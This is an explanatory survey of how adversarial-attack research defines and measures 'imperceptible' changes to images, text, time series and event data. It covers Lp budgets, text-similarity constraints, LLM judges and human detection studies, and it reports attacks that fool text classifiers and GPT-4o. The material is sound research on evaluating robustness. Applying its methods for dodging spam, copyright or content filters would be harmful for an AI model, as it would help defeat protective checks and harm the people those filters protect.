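# What counts as undetectable in adversarial attacks on text, time series and event data

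## What does "imperceptible" mean for an image, and why does the definition not carry over?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong after handling the original correctly. The best-known examples are photographs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace much of the interest in small alterations to a 2013 result by Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group took pictures that a leading image classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels slightly, which made the classifier mislabel them. The two versions typically looked the same to a person. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for text, for time series such as heartbeat recordings, and for event data, which records things that happen at particular moments, such as card payments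 or network packets.

Most work on adversarial attacks requires the altered input to look unaltered. For images, researchers express this as a limit on pixel differences, which is easy to state and quick to compute. Sentences, heartbeat traces and lists of events have no equally natural limit, so researchers who study them have had to find substitutes.

### The standard problem

Some vocabulary first. The perturbation is the difference between the original input and the altered one. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change that the rules allow under some stated measure. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, x′ for the altered input and f for the model. The loss L(f(x′), y) is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse for the correct label. The attacker's problem is then:

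maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε

D is the measure of distance, and for images it is nearly always an Lp norm. An Lp norm compares two lists of numbers position by position, raises each difference to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root:

‖x − x′‖p = (Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

Three versions of the Lp distance are used most. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, L∞ is the largest difference at any single position, and L0 (strictly a special case) is the number of positions that changed.

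A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails in ten classes, the most common rule is L∞ with a budget of 8/255, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses it. This rule lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The thumbnail holds 3,072 such values (1,024 pixels, three colours each), and the attacker may change all of them at once. If every value moves by the full 8 levels, the L∞ norm of the change is about 0.031 on a scale where 255 counts as 1, the L2 norm is about 1.74, and the L0 norm is 3,072, the maximum. Whether the change counts as small therefore depends on which norm is used.

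The attacker usually searches in small steps. At each step, they compute whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, change every value slightly in that direction, and bring any value more than 8 levels from the original back within that limit.

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs for which the attack finds an altered version that causes an error. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts only images that the model first got right, since otherwise the model's existing mistakes would count as successes for the attack. Work on defences more often reports robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that stay correct under every allowed change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports that an ordinary classifier scored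 91.67% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 39.15% when the attacker could move each colour value by one level out of 255. The attack success rate is therefore (91.67 − 39.15) / 91.67, or about 57%. At 8 levels the accuracy was 0.00%, a success rate of 100%. Robust accuracy measured by running an attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might find failures that this one missed.

These numbers mean little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For stealth, the threat model must also specify the observer, meaning any person or system that might notice the alteration.

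### One bound, two purposes

Researchers rely on a small ε for both validity and stealth. An attack is valid only if the altered picture still deserves its original label, because otherwise the model has not made an error. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, observe that attackers keep the norm small so that people will not notice the change, while defenders assume that any two pictures within the threshold belong to the same class. The budgets in *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, follow the defenders' reasoning that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the bound.

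Even for images, an Lp norm is only a computable proxy for what people see. In studies with 399 participants, Sharif and colleagues found that a small norm does not guarantee that two images look alike. Earlier work on slightly rotated or shifted images had already shown that images can look alike even when the norm of the difference between them is large. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) later compared pixel norms with the point at which people first notice a change, and concluded that none of the norms fits.

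Even at the standard budget, an attacked image may no longer fit its original label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 and collected the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that it then got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the attacked images. By their criteria, 727 no longer fitted the original label. Some had become ambiguous, and for 39% of the 727, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. The panel was small and drawn from the research team, and attacks on unusually robust models seem especially prone to this problem. Still, the 727 images make up roughly 7% of the test set, and the benchmark assumes that attacks within the budget leave the correct label unchanged.

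Stealth is even less predictable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people each saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with the same budget of 16. The researchers told them that half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. People picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from two others. These percentages are relative rankings, not detection rates, but they show that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

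The detection rates differ too. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to judge bird photographs one at a time. Participants did poorly when the budget was 1 or 2 levels and caught over 80% of the altered images at 8. In a second test in the 2026 study, people flagged only 27.4% at a budget of 8. The attacks were different, and Redgrave and Czajka's task was easier because participants saw sample alterations beforehand and then judged clean and altered versions of each photograph mixed into the same set of 50. It is hard to say which figure is the "real" visibility of 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) takes what seems a sensible approach, describing its 8/255 changes as small and making "no claim of invisibility". On one learned measure of visual similarity, those changes were about as large as the change from cropping two pixels off the picture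 and resizing it.

Stating the two purposes as separate conditions is cleaner. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) does this for attacks with no pixel bound, such as ones that recolour a background wall. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and the model must give it a different one. People's average rating of how modified the altered images look must also be within a set tolerance of their average rating for real images. In a study with 346 participants, all six attacks tested failed this last condition.

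### Where subtraction stops working

Comparing two inputs with an Lp norm requires that they be lists of the same length, that each position mean the same thing in both, and that values can change by small amounts. Images meet all of these conditions, but text meets almost none of them.

Words are discrete, so no word lies 3% of the way from "film" to another. A program may store words as numbers from a vocabulary list, but the difference between two of those numbers has no meaning, and inserting a word shifts every later word. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. In one of their examples, changing "film" to "films" in a hostile review flips a classifier's output from negative to positive, but anyone comparing the two versions can see the extra letter.

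In text, too, an edit can easily be valid without being stealthy, or the reverse. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" leaves a sentence that reads well but means something else. Changing it to "5umm3r's" keeps the meaning, but the tampering is obvious. In their subtlest example, the line begins "Am I gonna compare thee", which keeps the meaning but would still puzzle a reader who knows when the line was written. The number of changed words is a poor guide to which of these problems an edit will cause.

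Time series are more like images because they are lists of numbers that can be subtracted, but the result is often a poor measure of how different two series look. Suppose a heart monitor starts recording a fraction of a second late. The trace has the same shape and a cardiologist would read it the same way, but each sharp spike now lines up with a flat stretch of the original, so the position-by-position difference is as large as the spike itself. A slightly faster heartbeat can also produce large differences, so some researchers prefer distances such as dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time before comparing.

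The opposite failure also occurs, where a change that would go unnoticed in an image stands out in a trace. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022), which presents an attack on models that classify time series, illustrates this with two pictures. Changing one pixel of a photograph by 37.72% is hard to see, but changing one point of a heartbeat trace by the same relative amount is obvious. This is probably because a pixel sits among thousands of others in a textured scene, whereas people read a trace as a single line, and a displaced point puts a spike in it. Wang and colleagues call this a toy case, and it is one photograph and one trace rather than a measurement. Still, a change of 37.72% is about 96 levels out of 255, twelve times the usual budget, so the standard rule for images would forbid a pixel change that is hard to see.

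With event data, even subtracting the original from the altered version can fail. If a log has events at 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds and an attacker inserts one at 0.5 seconds, a position-by-position comparison shows the first event moved by half a second, the next three moved by one second each, and the last with no counterpart. A single insertion so looks like a change to the whole record. Events may also change order, or have types, such as a login or a purchase, with no numerical distance between them.

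Researchers can avoid some of these problems by summarising the data as a fixed list of features and limiting changes to those features, but the limit then needs a new justification. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes the Lp norm as a surrogate for human perception in image applications and as an arbitrary limit on the attacker elsewhere. For network traffic, the paper instead keeps altered features within the range of behaviour observed for a given class of traffic. This changes the meaning of stealth, because the altered record has to resemble other records and its distance from its own original matters less.

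### Who is looking

Detectability means how well a named observer can tell altered inputs from unaltered ones, and the answer changes with the observer.

A person who has the original image can compare it with the altered one. Sen and colleagues had participants press a key to strengthen a change until they just noticed it, and let them switch back to the original at any time. On a photograph of a cat, the median change at which participants noticed was 62 levels when 288 altered red values were scattered at random, and 37 levels when they lay around the cat's eyes. If s values each change by a levels, the Lp norm is a × s^(1/p) wherever those values are, so no choice of p can explain the difference.

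Sen and colleagues concede that, in practice, the person checking may never see the original. Someone reading a single email or looking at a single photograph can only judge whether it seems genuine. A picture shifted sideways by one pixel looks ordinary to this person, although Gilmer and colleagues point out that the shift is a large perturbation for most images under any Lp norm.

An automated detector may pick up statistical traces that no person could see but miss a garbled word that any reader would catch. Its success also depends on whether the attacker or the defender acts first. Gilmer and colleagues note that a fixed method for making adversarial examples produces a recognisable population of inputs, which a defender can learn to detect, but that an attacker who tailors the method to the defender's model does not produce such a stable population.

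An altered input may also have to work in the program that uses it. A malware file must still run, and a document must still open. The program doesn't check for suspicious inputs, but it will reject a malformed one that passes every other check. The distinction matters for event cameras, sensors that report individual brightness changes, because a change hidden in the raw event stream may be visible once software turns the events into a picture, or the reverse.

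Different attackers need to get past different observers, and some do not need to hide at all. Gilmer and colleagues sort the possible rules for an attack by what the attacker has to preserve.

| Rule set | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no person can tell it from the original | None that they found compelling |
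| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam, working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

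In the most instructive of these examples, the boxing stream, the pirate has to fool an automated copyright filter, but the viewers are on the pirate's side. They will accept odd cropping or a film of someone's television as long as they can follow the fight. In the disguise example, the guards are adversaries. Gilmer and colleagues also respond to the often-cited case of a self-driving car that misreads an altered stop sign, pointing out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

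In 2018, they looked for a real product or system whose attackers would strictly need an indistinguishable change. They did not find one, though more than fifty papers had worked under rules closest to that case. They grant that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny. Their failure to find such a system does not prove that none exists.

Carlini and colleagues defend the small-norm rules. They accept that these rules are "highly limited" but value their precision, and they think a model that fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. This is a good reason to keep using Lp bounds to test whether a model is fragile, but it does not help determine whether anyone would notice the attack, which depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues remark that a sentence that raises no suspicion in a kindergartner's homework might well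 look suspicious in an academic paper.

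## How do attacks on text measure how much they have changed?

Researchers have to decide what must stay the same in a text before they can limit how much it may change. Morris and colleagues sort the possible requirements, which they call constraints, into four kinds, and an attack can use any combination of them.

A semantics constraint requires the altered text to keep the original's meaning. TextFooler, a widely used attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, violated it by changing a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammaticality constraint forbids new grammatical errors. TextFooler introduced one when it changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". An overlap constraint requires the two texts to share most of their characters or words. Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"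 still meets it if "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", but not if "compare" also becomes "conpp$haaare". A non-suspicion constraint requires the text to look unmodified. TextFooler violated it by changing "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical and means roughly the same thing, but which hardly anyone would write.

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. A student who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs it to stay grammatical, while someone sharing a pirated PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion. Attacks that misspell words don't keep the text grammatical, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences don't keep much of the original wording. A change can also preserve a text's meaning but alter its correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that involves telling Modern from Early Modern English.

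An attack program needs numbers, so researchers replace each constraint with something a computer can calculate.

### Counting edits

Overlap is the easiest to compute. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. With d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, a program fills in the rest from

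d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a character, to insert one, and to keep or replace one. An inserted letter costs one edit and does not throw off the comparison of everything after it, as it would with an Lp norm.

For attacks that replace whole words, the usual measure is the share of words changed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write it as

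ρ = (1/L) Σ 1[wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′]

where L is the number of words and the bracket counts 1 for each position at which the words differ. This works only if the attack replaces words one for one. In their benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues allow attacks to change 30% of the words in news items, which average 44 words, and 10% in film reviews, which average 208. That comes to about 13 words and 21 words. They chose these limits by watching how attack performance changed as they loosened the rules, so the limits do not mark the point at which a reader would notice.

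Some researchers measure the change with overlap scores from machine translation, such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Morris and colleagues report that these scores take little computation but match human judgements of meaning less well than the methods below.

### Comparing meanings with vectors

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, learned largely from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. To compare two words, a program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

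cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" tend to get similar vectors because they appear in much the same sentences, so two words can have a high cosine and opposite meanings. Many attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

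A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a whole passage into one vector, so that a program can compare two passages by comparing their vectors. Attacks most often use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). It was a reasonable choice because its scores, as Morris and colleagues note, had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of similarity on a standard set of sentence pairs.

The measured change depends on how much of the text an attack compares and which earlier version it compares against. TextFooler encodes only the 15 words around each replacement, while BERT-Attack encodes the whole text, which makes the same replacement look smaller. BAE compares each new version with the one just before it, so a series of small changes could take the text far from the original without any single change failing the check.

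### Checking whether the text reads well

Attacks check grammar with proofreading software such as LanguageTool, a free program that combines thousands of hand-written rules for English with statistics on unusual word sequences. The attack counts the errors the software finds before and after a change and rejects the change if the count rises.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. If the model gives word wᵢ the probability p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) after reading the words before it, then for a text of N words

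perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gave every word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. Perplexity can be calculated without the original text, so of these measures it comes closest to the position of a reader who sees only the altered text. But it depends heavily on the kind of text. The attack in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) produced altered texts with an average perplexity of about 293 for short news items and 90 for long film reviews. The attack itself uses the increase in perplexity over the original text.

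### One sentence, two rewrites

An attack could change "The service was quick" to "The service was quixk" by replacing one letter, or to "The service was slow" by swapping in an antonym.

| Measure | "quixk" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 1 | 5 |
| Share of words changed | 25% | 25% |
| New spelling errors | 1 | 0 |
| Meaning kept | Yes | No |

The typo is the smaller change when measured by edit distance, but the antonym is smaller when measured by spelling errors. Both change the same share of words. The antonym would very likely also have lower perplexity, since people often write that service was slow. Edit distance gives the sensible answer here partly by luck. Changing "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is not safe" takes one letter and adds no spelling or grammar errors, but it reverses the meaning.

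*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports similarity scores for two sentences with opposite meanings. One calls a project "a complete success, exceeding all expectations", and the other calls it "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gives the pair a cosine similarity of 0.82, and BERTScore, which matches each word in one text to the closest word in the other, gives 0.96. The paper also describes an attack that rewrote a spam message as a polite note about billing, with the same phone number. The researchers judge that the note still serves the spammer's purpose, but its USE score is only 0.29, which makes the rewrite a much larger change than the contradiction by that measure.

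### How a synonym attack uses these measures

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) sets out the steps that most synonym-swapping attacks follow. The attack lists candidate replacements for each word and decides which words to try first, usually by estimating how much each one affects the model's answer. It then tries replacements one at a time and discards any new version of the text that fails the constraints. If a version passes, the attack may submit it to the model, and the search ends when the model gives a wrong answer.

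The constraints matter a lot because the search tries many versions of a text and keeps one that fools the model. If the constraints have a weakness, the search is likely to find texts that pass because of it.

The number of queries can also reveal an attacker, but no measure of the text captures it. Li and colleagues cap queries at the number of candidates per word times the number of words, which is 2,200 for an average news item. Guo and colleagues allow between 50 and 1,000 queries, partly because sending many near-identical inputs may expose the sender.

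The five attacks below use very different standards for how similar the altered text must be to the original. The figures come from Chiang and Lee's survey of the methods.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms | None | None |
| TextFooler | The 50 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding | 0.5 | 0.878 |
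| BERT-Attack | 48 guesses by the language model BERT for a blanked-out word | None | 0.7 or lower, depending on the dataset |
| BAE | BERT's guesses with the original word left in place | None | 0.936, against the previous version |
| TextFooler-Adjusted | As TextFooler | 0.9 | 0.98 |

Morris and colleagues built TextFooler-Adjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler that also runs LanguageTool. Thresholds from different papers may not be on the same scale. Li and colleagues use 0.84 and say they follow TextFooler, for which Chiang and Lee list 0.878. These are probably the same limit, because two vectors half a radian apart have a cosine of 0.878, and dividing that angle by π and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.841.

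### Are the replacements synonyms?

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but the PWWS attack takes candidate replacements from every sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". The candidates also include "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense, as in "I recommend staying at home".

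Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items in which the PWWS attack had replaced a total of 26,600 words to fool a topic classifier built on BERT. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. The attack changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and, in an item about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood, changed "blood" to "lineage".

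Chiang and Lee sorted the words with software that first guesses the sense of each word in its sentence, so some words are probably in the wrong group. For the same attack and classifier, a breakdown in the paper's appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2%, with 6.7% in no recognised category. The exact shares are uncertain, but the appendix shows much the same pattern for three other classifiers.

The other sources of candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and generated 30 candidates for each by three methods. The counter-fitted embedding produced an average of 0.22 synonyms per list that matched the word's sense in the text, and 1.01 that matched a different sense. BERT averaged 0.14 and 0.58 when the original word was left in the text, and 0.08 and 0.36 when it was blanked out. BERT's lists also contained an occasional antonym. With every method,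 more than 27 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word.

For the word "Team" in a headline about a private space launch, the embedding's candidates included "Appliance", "Computers" and "Chore". BERT, with the word blanked out, offered "helicopter", "charity" and "pilot". These words could plausibly fill the gap, but BERT's task doesn't require the new word to mean the same as the old one. WordNet is a strict standard and surely lacks some acceptable substitutes, but "helicopter" is unlikely to be one of them.

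### Do the filters catch the bad ones?

A poor list of candidates would do little harm if the constraints removed the bad ones, so Chiang and Lee tested the constraints as well. They first measured how well a threshold on word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of word, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The threshold scored 0.980 against antonyms (a figure corrected in the paper's 2023 revision) and 0.90 to 0.92 against random words. It scored only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.433, which is worse than chance, against other forms of the same word.

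A stricter similarity threshold can make the grammar worse. "Recommends" tends to score as more similar to "recommend" than a true synonym does, so raising the threshold removes synonyms and keeps words with the wrong ending. TextFooler-Adjusted, which uses high thresholds, changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

The grammar checker LanguageTool missed most of the errors that Chiang and Lee deliberately introduced into news items. They took 1,039 items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. It found nothing wrong with an item containing "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal", where the original had "won".

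Researchers tested sentence encoders by replacing between one and ten words in each news item with a single kind of substitute, then measuring the text's similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). On average, antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, and synonyms that fit the word's meaning in context scored no better than synonyms for its other meanings. Even random common words left the average at roughly 0.80 or higher, while the minimum similarity that attacks require is often around 0.85 or lower. Scores for individual texts overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones.

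Similarity scores probably stay high after an antonym swap partly because an encoder compresses the whole passage into one vector, and most of the words are unchanged. Scores rose further when Chiang and Lee encoded the whole text instead of a 15-word window. Antonyms also share a topic and a grammatical role with the words they replace, so a network that has learned from context probably places "success" and "failure" close together. Sultana and colleagues cite earlier tests in which BERT handled antonyms and negation poorly.

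Chiang and Lee's explanation is that most encoders aren't trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. Results from other encoders support this. Two small models fine-tuned on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, although the one Chiang and Lee describe in more detail still could not tell right word senses from wrong ones. A model trained on a billion text pairs behaved much like USE, so more data of the usual kind doesn't seem to fix the problem.

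This also explains how USE scores can match human judgments fairly well on a standard benchmark and still fail here. Ordinary sentence pairs differ in many words, so shared vocabulary is a useful clue to shared meaning. An attack produces pairs that share nearly all their words, so whether they mean the same thing depends on the few that differ.

### Language models as judges

A newer method uses a large language model to check whether the meaning has stayed the same. Sultana and colleagues do this inside their attack, which rewrites whole messages. A language model rates the similarity of the original and the rewrite from 1 to 10, and the attack accepts only rewrites that score above a threshold. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the success-and-failure pair 1, so it avoided the encoder's worst mistake.

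Sultana and colleagues still report USE and BERTScore alongside the judge's ratings, and the measures can differ greatly. When Meta's Llama-3-70B rewrote hateful tweets and judged the results, its average rating was 7.7 out of 10, while the average USE similarity was 0.10. USE also gave a low score to the spam message that kept its purpose, so the low average does not prove that the judge was wrong. But when the researchers read the rewrites themselves, they found that Llama had given high ratings to messages that kept only fragments of the original and to some fake news rewrites that added invented scenarios.

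Rewriting also made many hateful and toxic posts milder. In one tweet, "this person" replaced an insult, and it is doubtful whether the result still counts as hate speech. In another case, a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a government loan guarantee became a claim that he had supported it. Someone would have to check the new claim separately before calling it false. A classifier that labels such a text differently from the original may be correct.

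The ratings are also coarser than a ten-point scale suggests. Llama rated dissimilar pairs 1 or 2 and similar pairs 6 or above, never 3 to 5. The researchers set its threshold at 6 and GPT-4o's at 7. In their main experiments, the same model wrote the altered text, judged it and served as the target, so it could easily miss its own errors when judging. The researchers recommend GPT-4o over Llama as the judge.

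The judge's rating also depends on the question asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two sentences are may give a high rating because only a few words differ, and they advise asking whether the change preserves the meaning. The same caution seems sensible when the judge is a language model.

Guo and colleagues keep the older measures and add GPT-4o as a judge. Their attack starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the target model, then looks for better versions using a weighted score: 50% for the share of words changed, 25% for USE similarity, 15% for grammar and 10% for perplexity. GPT-4o then labels the altered texts and marks each as fully understood or not. On news items, with the smallest query budget, the average USE similarity was 0.85. GPT-4o gave 87.4% of these texts their original label but marked only 15.5% as fully understood. News items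 are often clipped and full of abbreviations, so interpreting the 15.5% fairly would require the same figure for unaltered items. Even so, a text can pass a typical threshold for USE similarity and keep its topic while making little sense.

A wrong label from the judge is harder to interpret, because the alteration may have changed the text's meaning or only caused the judge to misclassify it. GPT-4o is vulnerable to such errors too. In the same paper, attacks aimed directly at a version of it succeeded on 72% of film reviews.

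### How well the judges match people

Guo and colleagues also had ten volunteers label film reviews altered by five attacks, using 50 reviews per attack from each of two datasets. For every attack, the volunteers' accuracy was within about four percentage points of GPT-4o's. Ranking the attacks by the volunteers' accuracy or by GPT-4o's gives the same first and last, but a different order for the three in between. The volunteers saw texts made with a larger query budget than the ones GPT-4o labelled, so the comparison is between averages over different texts.

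*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) makes a more direct comparison. Three English teachers and ChatGPT rated 100 pairs of original and altered news titles for each of three attacks. They rated how fluent each title was and how well the altered one kept the original's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Titles | Fluency: teachers | Fluency: ChatGPT | Meaning kept: teachers | Meaning kept: ChatGPT |
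|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.55 | 4.32 | Not rated | 5.00 (identical pairs) |
| TextFooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

The teachers and ChatGPT both rated BAE's titles the best of the altered titles and found that all three attacks did damage. ChatGPT was more lenient on nearly every measure, especially for BAE. The teachers' average score for meaning was 3.02, almost exactly neutral, while ChatGPT's was 3.71, close to agreement that the meaning survived. If an attack used these ratings to filter its rewrites, the gap would matter most for the better ones, because their scores are near a plausible threshold.

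A filter also has to be right about individual texts, and averages can hide disagreement about them. Chiang and Lee checked this on a different task, comparing how teachers and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rated short stories. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two raters put items in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. Between the model and the teachers, τ ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance to the story's prompt, although both rated human-written stories higher on average than machine-written ones. The teachers agreed only weakly with one another about grammar, so the low τ there partly reflects how hard grammar is to rate.

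These models date from early 2023, and current ones are much stronger and may well match people better. Researchers use models despite the imperfect match because they cost much less than human raters. A teacher charged $140 to rate 200 stories, and the model cost less than $5.

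## Do people notice when a text has been altered?

People who read a short text, and know that a program may have changed some of its words, notice more often than not. The most thorough evidence comes from Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), who surveyed 378 adults for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*

The researchers ran nine word-replacement attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack, on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from two collections of film reviews, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, and from Yelp, where customers rate businesses. The survey drew on a pool of over 3,000 texts. Every altered review in it had fooled its model, and the attacks had changed up to 40% of the words.

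Each participant first read ten reviews one at a time, five altered and five untouched, and never saw two versions of the same review. They labeled each one positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the words that seemed to have changed.

People gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals. Suspiciousness, the share of texts that people judge to be altered when they can't see the original, was 60.33% for the altered reviews and 21.43% for the unaltered ones. Participants saw equal numbers of each, so they correctly identified about 69% of the reviews as altered or unaltered, where guessing would give 50%. In an earlier test of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues, ten judges were right 69.2% of the time.

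Measuring how alterations affect the labels people choose also requires a comparison with untouched text. Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that people put 28.14% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the untouched reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected | Altered words found when people knew the number |
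|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Untouched reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

People suspected relatively few of the reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, but they labelled those reviews correctly barely more often than chance. Both methods choose replacement words with a language model, and these words tend to read well whether or not they keep the meaning. People suspected FGA's reviews least. This may be partly because FGA never changed more than 20% of the words, though IGA had the same limit and people suspected 59.1% of its reviews.

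Localisation is the share of altered words that people can point out. Dyrmishi and colleagues call it "detectability" and report 45.28%, but people marked words only in reviews they already suspected. If the unsuspected reviews count as complete misses, the share falls to about 27%. In a separate task, participants knew how many words had changed in each review and found 52.38% of them. That is at least twice what they would have found by picking at random, since the attacks had changed between a fifth and a quarter of the words in these reviews, judging by the counts in the paper's appendix.

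### What made people suspicious

Readers found reviews with more altered words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of altered words did not correlate with validity. This makes sense because one replaced word can reverse a film review's verdict, while ten clumsy synonyms may leave it intact. Limiting the share of words changed, as these attacks usually do, therefore helps hide the changes but does little to preserve the meaning.

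People were much more likely to suspect an altered review when they found its meaning unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is not far above the rate for untouched reviews.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report no positive link between grammar errors and suspicion, and even that people found more errors in the reviews they took to be human. This conclusion is probably wrong, because participants were asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?" and the paper's discussion seems to take "yes" to mean that a review contained errors. In the paper's table, participants suspected 44.6% of the altered reviews for which they answered "yes", 73.0% of those for which they answered "no" and 63.6% of those for which they were not sure. These figures link bad grammar with more suspicion, as one would expect.

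Two other odd results in the paper also make sense if "yes" meant good grammar. People apparently found fewer errors as the number of altered words rose, although the proofreading program LanguageTool found more. They also apparently found the most errors in CLARE's reviews when reading them alone, but the fewest new errors when comparing them with the originals. The results for BERT-Attack were the reverse. Dyrmishi (2023) has published the raw answers, which should settle the matter.

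The comparison with the originals does not have this problem, because people judged whether the alteration had introduced errors. They thought it had in 40.6% of cases, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts.

### How far the results carry

All the reviews were in English and at most 50 words long, and sentiment was the only task. The attacks only replaced words, so the results may not hold for insertions and deletions. People may also react differently to formal writing, where they expect fewer mistakes.

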